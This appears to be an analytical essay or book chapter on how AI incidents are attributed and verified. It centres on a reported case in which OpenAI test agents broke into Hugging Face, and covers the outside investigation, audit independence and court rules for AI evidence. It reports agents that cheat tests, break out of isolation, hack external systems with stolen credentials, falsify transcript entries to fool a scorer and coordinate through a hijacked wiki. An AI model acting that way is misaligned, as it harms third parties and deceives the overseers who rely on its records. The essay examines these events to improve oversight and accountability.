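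A victim's logs record the commands that arrive but rarely identify the model that wrote them. The developer has the missing evidence, if it looks for it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, to steal the test's solutions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, set the two companies' statements side by side and called OpenAI's a confession. In the same post, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and nobody seems to have seriously disputed since then that OpenAI's models were responsible.

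Many people complained that OpenAI had said too little. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, who wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to explore. On July 28, OpenAI released more facts, including that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Around the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

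In its first statement, in July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but the technical report OpenAI published in August dates the discovery to July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. The report also lists earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

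### What the confession proves

A company's habit of denying trouble doesn't make its admissions less credible, as the earlier model of a biased source showed, and OpenAI's admission carried legal risk. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) says that the break-in "could be considered a federal crime". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but still acknowledged that the breach was serious.

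The admission may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems, because the company might not have been able to stay silent. Hugging Face had already called in forensic specialists and the police. On July 20 OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face about stolen credentials, which would have invited questions. By then, OpenAI's realistic choice was probably between admitting what had happened and letting somebody else reveal it. The admission also made its technology look impressive, since OpenAI described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

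None of this makes the attribution much less credible. If its models had not done it, OpenAI would have had almost no reason to claim responsibility for a break-in, even a flattering one. The victim also had its own logs and could have objected if they contradicted OpenAI's account. But a confession made under pressure is weak evidence that the company would volunteer an incident nobody else had noticed.

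OpenAI's statement also mixed admissions with claims that helped it. The company wrote in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. In its technical report, it added that the attack had no impact on customer data. These claims may all be true, but the admissions don't make them more credible, because a company with something to hide would make the same claims.

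A developer can honestly admit to an incident and still be wrong about why it happened. OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked, because many already had a way to produce the right answers and were trying to make those answers look legitimate. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer key better would not have removed the second motive.

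### What the outside investigators had

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, along with Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. Greenblatt had publicly demanded answers a few days earlier, and so was at least not an obvious choice for a company that wanted a friendly reviewer. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26. It describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

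The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze what they found. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they concealed their actions. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI itself asked for the question of whether the hacking test's design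 had contributed, and the investigators found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. That finding is probably right and useful, but a skeptic will notice that the agreed scope included possible faults in a test designed by outsiders and excluded possible faults in OpenAI's safeguards.

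The second and third visits show how much depends on who selects the evidence. At first the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, the full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" with the larger set. This can happen even if the first set was chosen honestly, because selecting transcripts by searching for an attack makes the attack seem to be what the agents were mainly doing.

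The investigators could partly check whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Their analysis also supported July 13 as the date the agents lost access, which is when Hugging Face reported cutting them off. This agreement is more valuable than another statement from OpenAI because it connects the developer's records with the victim's.

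### Redactions and the wish to be invited back

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. Readers normally can't tell a harmless cut from a damaging one, and in Milgrom's theory of disclosure, silence stops being informative under this condition. To address this, the investigators put a *redaction statement* on the first page, which says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

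The redaction statement works because OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement. When OpenAI wanted something removed, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. According to one note, for instance, OpenAI cut some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. If the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe an important cut, the redaction statement would have had to disclose that something important was missing. This made it hard for OpenAI to hide content without readers knowing.

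The report also marks smaller changes. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the published report puts paraphrased excerpts in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations.

But readers of a redaction statement have to trust the investigators to judge what is important. The statement also covers only what was important to the investigators' conclusions, which concern only the agreed questions, so it might not cover a fact about OpenAI's safeguards that matters a great deal to a legislator. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI's own report. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He could have been right without contradicting the investigators.

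Wijk and colleagues disclosed a subtler influence in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and its staff did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They still stood by their substantive claims.

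Few auditors would volunteer that they want to be invited back, and the disclosure makes the investigators look more honest. It doesn't remove the bias, but it tells readers which way the bias probably runs, because someone who wants another invitation has a reason to soften criticism but not to invent it. Readers can therefore take the alarming findings close to face value, such as that over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The compliments, such as the remark that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", deserve less weight.

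### Falsified records and credulous analysts

Investigators of an ordinary computer crime worry that the culprit tampered with the logs, and here the agents had openly discussed doing so. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. These entries showed the agent taking one action when it had taken another.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They did not seem to be trying to deceive human investigators. But the 7 percent is a minimum, since the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, and skillful falsifications would be harder to find.

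The investigators found no subtle falsifications, which is better evidence against widespread tampering than against a few cases. Suppose the search had a 10 percent chance of catching each subtle falsification. If 20 transcripts contained one, the search would have missed them all only 12 percent of the time, so finding none is fairly good evidence against tampering on that scale. If only five transcripts contained one, the search would have missed them all 59 percent of the time. The investigators' best argument, which doesn't depend on the search, is that agents would not have gone straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so some half-successful attempts should have been visible.

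The investigators were less sure about the days after July 13. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages in the meantime, but they could not rule it out.

The second problem of proof was that no human could read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out passages for people to check. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. It once overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

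The AI analysis was also credulous. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a misleading description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI analyst review the episode, and its review suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. Those agents were part of the same attack, so their approval didn't justify the change.

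Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Hugging Face had been in a better position, partly by accident. Commercial models had refused to process its attack logs because the logs looked like hacking, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, on its own computers. That model could also have made mistakes, but it had no connection to the attackers.

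These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Software can count messages, and people can check the count on a sample. Judgments about motive depend much more on which passages the AI analyst selected and how it summarized them. The investigators feared that their AI analysts had been too charitable about the agents' deceptions and had also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Because these errors point in different directions, a reader can't correct for them simply by assuming the truth was worse.

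### Was it independent?

The critics mostly accepted the investigators' findings but objected to the limits on what the investigators were allowed to look for. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but pointed out that the company that built the models "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and Blumenthal's letter repeated the charge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

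In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes two researchers with related complaints. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, compared the review to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR wanted to stay in the company's good graces. Krueger's point is largely conceded in the report's footnote.

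Some readers went further in online discussions of the report. They argued that a company with a right to edit the report, and the power to deny access next time, had arranged good publicity for itself, and that the public should not call the result independent. One thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that the agents' coordination had started before the period they were studying. The investigators had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced their participation and a public withdrawal would have embarrassed it.

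The investigators answered that the causes of the behavior had been outside the agreed scope, as their report states, and that OpenAI had been forthcoming when they asked for more data. They also agreed with much of the criticism. Cotra wrote that people shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

If the three investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning, and would not have learned how many transcripts contained falsified entries or that the first explanation of the motive was doubtful. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that nothing required OpenAI to make so much detail public. On balance, the investigators seem to have been right to stay. But the critics are right that calling the arrangement "independent" overstates it, because the investigators could draw their own conclusions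 from the evidence they received but could not decide which questions needed answering.

### The message board nobody had mentioned

Nine days after the report came out, the public learned of a related incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a September 4 Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter, describes how AI agents took over a little-used German programming wiki in May and used it to trade tips on cheating in tests. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the internet for unauthorized AI activity.

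This time outsiders had to identify the developer without an admission from the company. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI employees, and according to Nolan the agents stopped abruptly after such visits.

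These clues differ in strength. Suppose a reader initially gave a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the agents were OpenAI's. Suppose also that each clue was more likely if they were: 10 times for the names, 3 times for the Microsoft servers and 20 times for the abrupt stop just after OpenAI employees turned up. If the clues were independent, the odds would rise to 200 to 1. But a hoaxer could have chosen the names and rented the servers, so a reader who suspects a hoax should give those two clues little weight. A hoaxer would have had more trouble arranging for the employees to turn up when they did. That clue alone brings the odds to 20 to 3, or about 87 percent.

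Reuters also cited two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Before publication, OpenAI said it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. Afterward, it confirmed the incident, described it as similar to others it had disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such behavior. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

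The wiki episode made the reassurances that came with OpenAI's July confession about Hugging Face less credible, though it did not undermine the confession itself. OpenAI had said in July that it knew of no other activity on the same scale, which may have been literally accurate, since nobody had broken into a company through the wiki. But readers now had an example of what the company left out when no victim was likely to expose it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers who went looking for more kept finding other sites where such agents had gathered.

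### What lawmakers and METR asked for

Politicians from both parties treated the attribution as settled and turned to how to respond. A news story republished by Representative Lieu's office describes two bills proposed in July. One would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits from auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce.

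Attempts to get more evidence from OpenAI were less successful. Representative Casar's office called the company's written answers "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Liu reports that at a hearing on September 30, Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony for the hearing.

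No American law required OpenAI to disclose either incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. A deadline would especially help with attribution, because a developer that must report by a fixed date can't wait to see whether anyone else discovers the incident.

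On July 28, a day before its staff reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether particular training had encouraged the behavior, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months and proposed a narrower inquiry first to establish basic facts.

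| Access METR proposed | What its staff and Greenblatt had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
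| Remove parts of the training data and see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The first row may matter most. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it kept investigators from putting the model back in a similar situation to see whether it would behave the same way, which is the closest thing to an experiment that an incident allows. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies by May, so whether this one was part of a pattern was a practical question.

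### Two attributions without a confession

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts the later incident with this campaign, which people directed even though Claude carried out most of the operations by itself.

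Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published nothing they could check. Reports of this kind usually contain *indicators of compromise*, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that attackers leave behind, so that other defenders can search their own systems for them. Anthropic gave none. It also didn't name the victims, so outsiders couldn't check its account against the victims' logs. And it had to correct its statement about the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

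Anthropic went against its own interest when it admitted that spies had misused Claude and that Claude had sometimes invented results. But it lost nothing by blaming China, and it kept its evidence for doing so private. No later disclosure seems to have settled whether China was responsible. The Hugging Face attack made it much easier to believe that AI agents could do most of the work in an intrusion, but it is not evidence about who was instructing Claude in 2025.

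The American government had a similar problem after hackers stole and published many files from Sony Pictures in November 2014. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. It cited similarities to malware that North Korea had used before and some shared internet addresses, and said it had to withhold other evidence to protect its sources. North Korea denied involvement. Several security experts, including Bruce Schneier, were unconvinced because hackers can copy each other's code and route attacks through the same servers.

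The government then released its evidence in stages. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their internet addresses, exposing ones that only North Koreans used. The New York Times reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks before the attack, which would explain the FBI's confidence. In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, that took well over 100 pages to trace the email and social media accounts behind the attack. Its claims have not been tested at trial, but it gave doubters specific connections to dispute, which the first announcement had not.

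OpenAI took five days to settle who had attacked Hugging Face, while the case against North Korea took almost four years to lay out in public. The answer came quickly because the company had the agents' transcripts and chose to admit responsibility. Hugging Face at first thought the agents might be running on a downloaded model on rented computers. In that case, there might have been no developer with transcripts to search, and investigators would have had only the kind of clues the FBI started with in 2014.

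## Independent auditors, court tests and proofs anyone can check

OpenAI chose the people who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, agreed with them on the questions and could redact their report. A reader who distrusts OpenAI may so discount the findings, even if the investigators were honest. Some procedures try to remove this reason for suspicion. A regulator can stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. A court can require whoever offers a technical finding to show that the method is reliable before a jury hears the result. Or the source of a finding can give skeptics what they need to check it themselves.

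### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays the auditor comes from India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

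Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Some auditors still sold reports for as little as $200, less than the readings usually cost to take, so they presumably invented some of the readings. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a perfunctory review.

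The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly picked half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
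- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut that share by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Emissions from plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

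To see how much more informative a clean report became, suppose half of all readings are truly above the limit and auditors always report the other half correctly. Out of 100 readings under the old system, the regulator would see 50 true reports of compliance and 29 false ones, so a clean report would be wrong 37 percent of the time. Under the new system, it would see 50 true reports and 6 false ones, so a clean report would be wrong 11 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean report would rise from 1.7 to about 8.

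Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most, though Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment does show that certificates and rotation were not enough while the plant was still the auditor's customer.

### Auditors inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI's chief executive made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive this access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups to work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026),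 its team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
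| Access | Three visits a year to take readings | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Work within an agreed scope, such as six people for four months (Apollo Research) or a six-week review (Transluce) |
| Control over publication | Auditor reports to the regulator by a fixed date | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

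METR's access at Anthropic is wider than the assessors' access at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

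METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic had named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has closer financial ties to the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no customer uses Anthropic's coding tool on a larger scale than Accenture. Anthropic itself said the money should come from a pool or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Until there is a pool like the one Gujarat used, a skeptic has little reason to consider Accenture financially independent of the company it is evaluating.

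Neither AI company has announced anything closely resembling Gujarat's repeat readings. Assessors in one building could check each other, but Apollo Research and Transluce have different tasks. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests without knowing the first team's results, if the company kept the tested model available.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows how much a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with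 a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. After a similar exercise in the spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had stated that the companies removed nothing important beyond what it noted. With heavier redactions, readers must trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. Readers who trust METR more than Anthropic are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's word.

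METR's published criticisms of Anthropic show that it does not simply endorse whatever the company writes. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report was inadequate to support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, and a friendly reviewer might also criticize the reasoning while accepting the conclusion.

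### Whether anyone believes them more

The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors became more truthful, but it didn't measure whether anyone believed them more. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. That would be indirect evidence of belief, though some managers may just have been nervous about the unannounced visits. The regulator later began assigning auditors at random across the state, which suggests it valued the results. Neither fact shows how people who distrusted the regulator itself would have reacted.

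*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) tested belief more directly. It gave 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors noticed when a trial was more rigorous, but they discounted industry-funded trials at every level of rigor. Changing who pays for a trial can therefore make an expert audience more willing to act on its findings. The experiment can't show whether the discount was the right size, because the trials were fictional.

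For AI evaluators, the evidence is only anecdotal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that METR's November report led many people to expect faster progress, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. People may have found the report more convincing because it came from outside the labs, but it also included new data on unreleased models, which would have been a good reason to change their minds no matter who published it.

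Other readers moved their suspicion from the company to the evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

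Publishing these ties makes METR look candid but doesn't weaken them. Assigning evaluators at random would answer more of the objection, since the company could no longer favor an evaluator its staff knew and liked. This would require enough qualified evaluators to choose from and a body with the power to assign them. If most of those evaluators come from the same small community, random assignment won't satisfy a critic who distrusts that community.

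### What a court asks before the jury hears a result

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific testimony before admitting it. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions, which cover its usefulness, its data, its methods and how the expert applied them.

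A program's output can reach a court without passing this test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of facial recognition. If an expert relies on the program's output, Rule 702 applies. But a party might call a witness who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the program works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies then, and the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine the program.

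The committee's answer was a new Rule 707, which it put out for public comment in August 2025. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the evidence would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702. More than 70 comments arrived, and they conflicted:

- A few commenters thought the rule premature, because there was no problem yet to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that such evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases.
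- Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.
- Some wanted the rule to require advance notice to the other side, and some wanted AI evidence to have requirements of its own.
- Some would never admit AI output without an expert to explain it. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and limited it to artificial intelligence. The left column of the table lists the four conditions in the revised text, and the right column shows how a judge might apply them to a detector that labels a video as fake.

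| The party offering the evidence must establish that it | For a deepfake detector |
| --- | --- |
| "will help the trier of fact" | Jurors could not judge the video as well by eye |
| "is based on sufficient facts or data" | The clip is clear and complete enough to analyze |
| "is the product of reliable principles and methods" | Independent tests show a low false-alarm rate |
| reliably applies those principles and methods to the case | The tests included compressed video like this clip |

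Under the revised text, meeting these conditions "ordinarily requires" an expert, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note mentions convincing validation tests with low error rates. It also tells judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent can get access to it, for instance through a research license. A bare score, like the 96.9 percent that people cited as proof of Benjamin Netanyahu's death, would be unlikely to meet this standard.

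The rule is not in force. The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to have technology experts examine it at its fall meeting, partly to find out whether courts need such a rule.

The committee has also drafted and held in reserve a rule for the opposite problem, in which someone dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. The person making that claim would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the recording was fabricated. Only then would the other side have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee saw no urgency, because only 15 federal judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

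Screening by judges can make evidence more persuasive. In *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009), Schweitzer and Saks found that people trusted scientific evidence more when they encountered it in a trial, apparently because they assumed a judge had checked it. That trust helps jurors only if judges screen well, and federal courts admitted fingerprint testimony for decades while examiners claimed an error rate of zero. To limit this effect, the draft note to Rule 707 advises judges to tell jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong.

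### What defendants want to inspect

Disputes over DNA software show what skeptical people ask for when a program's output is used as evidence against them. When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst may be unable to separate the profiles by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the mixture and calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect's presence in it. In a 2016 murder case in Potsdam, New York, STRmix linked the defendant to material from under the victim's fingernail, but TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use.

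Defendants have asked for the source code, and developers have resisted because it is a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the maker of TrueAllele offered to let a defense expert read the code under supervision, with only handwritten notes allowed and a $1 million liability if secrets got out. The company argued that reading 170,000 lines of code would reveal little and that the program should be judged by validation studies. The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order. It reasoned that studies of the method could not establish that programmers had implemented it correctly.

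In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, acknowledged that such an error, a coding fault in STRmix, had affected results in 60 criminal cases. New York City's crime laboratory had its own program, and in 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to a defendant's expert. The expert found that the program sometimes dropped part of the data from its calculation, which the published descriptions of the method did not mention. The laboratory stood by its results. Caproni now sits on the committee that is drafting Rule 707.

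Validation studies and code inspection catch different faults. Suppose an error affects only samples with some unusual feature, which make up 1 case in 500. A validation study with 200 samples would miss it about 67 percent of the time, while a programmer reading the right lines might see it at once. But inspection can't show how often a correctly written method gives the wrong answer about real mixtures. A defendant has good reason to want both, along with a working copy of the program to test on samples whose contents are known.

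Inspecting the code helps less with modern AI. A neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers produced by training, so a defense expert could read all the code and still not know why a detector flagged a video. According to the committee's note, if nobody can explain a process, a judge should usually find that the party offering it hasn't shown it to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate in validation studies. Access to a working copy then matters more than the code, because the opponent can use it to look for failures that the developer's tests missed.

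### Letting an opponent run the test

The same access would let a critic repeat an AI company's safety test. In the earlier worked example, the listener was 10 percent sure of the danger and gave even odds that the company would announce danger whatever its test showed. The company's announcement raised the listener's belief to 17 percent. If a critic who usually denies such dangers then runs a separate test of the same quality and also reports danger, that report goes against the critic's interest, so it keeps the test's full likelihood ratio of 18. The listener should then be about 78 percent sure of the danger.

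For this to work, the opponent needs the model, the test materials and enough computing power. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The two sides also have to agree beforehand on what result would count as danger. They need to set a threshold, choose how to analyze the data, and decide what happens if the uncertainty spans the threshold. In its November assessment, METR used Anthropic's index of model capabilities to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a company had promised only to act once progress doubled,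 one side could choose an analysis that put the figure above 2 and the other could choose one that put it below.

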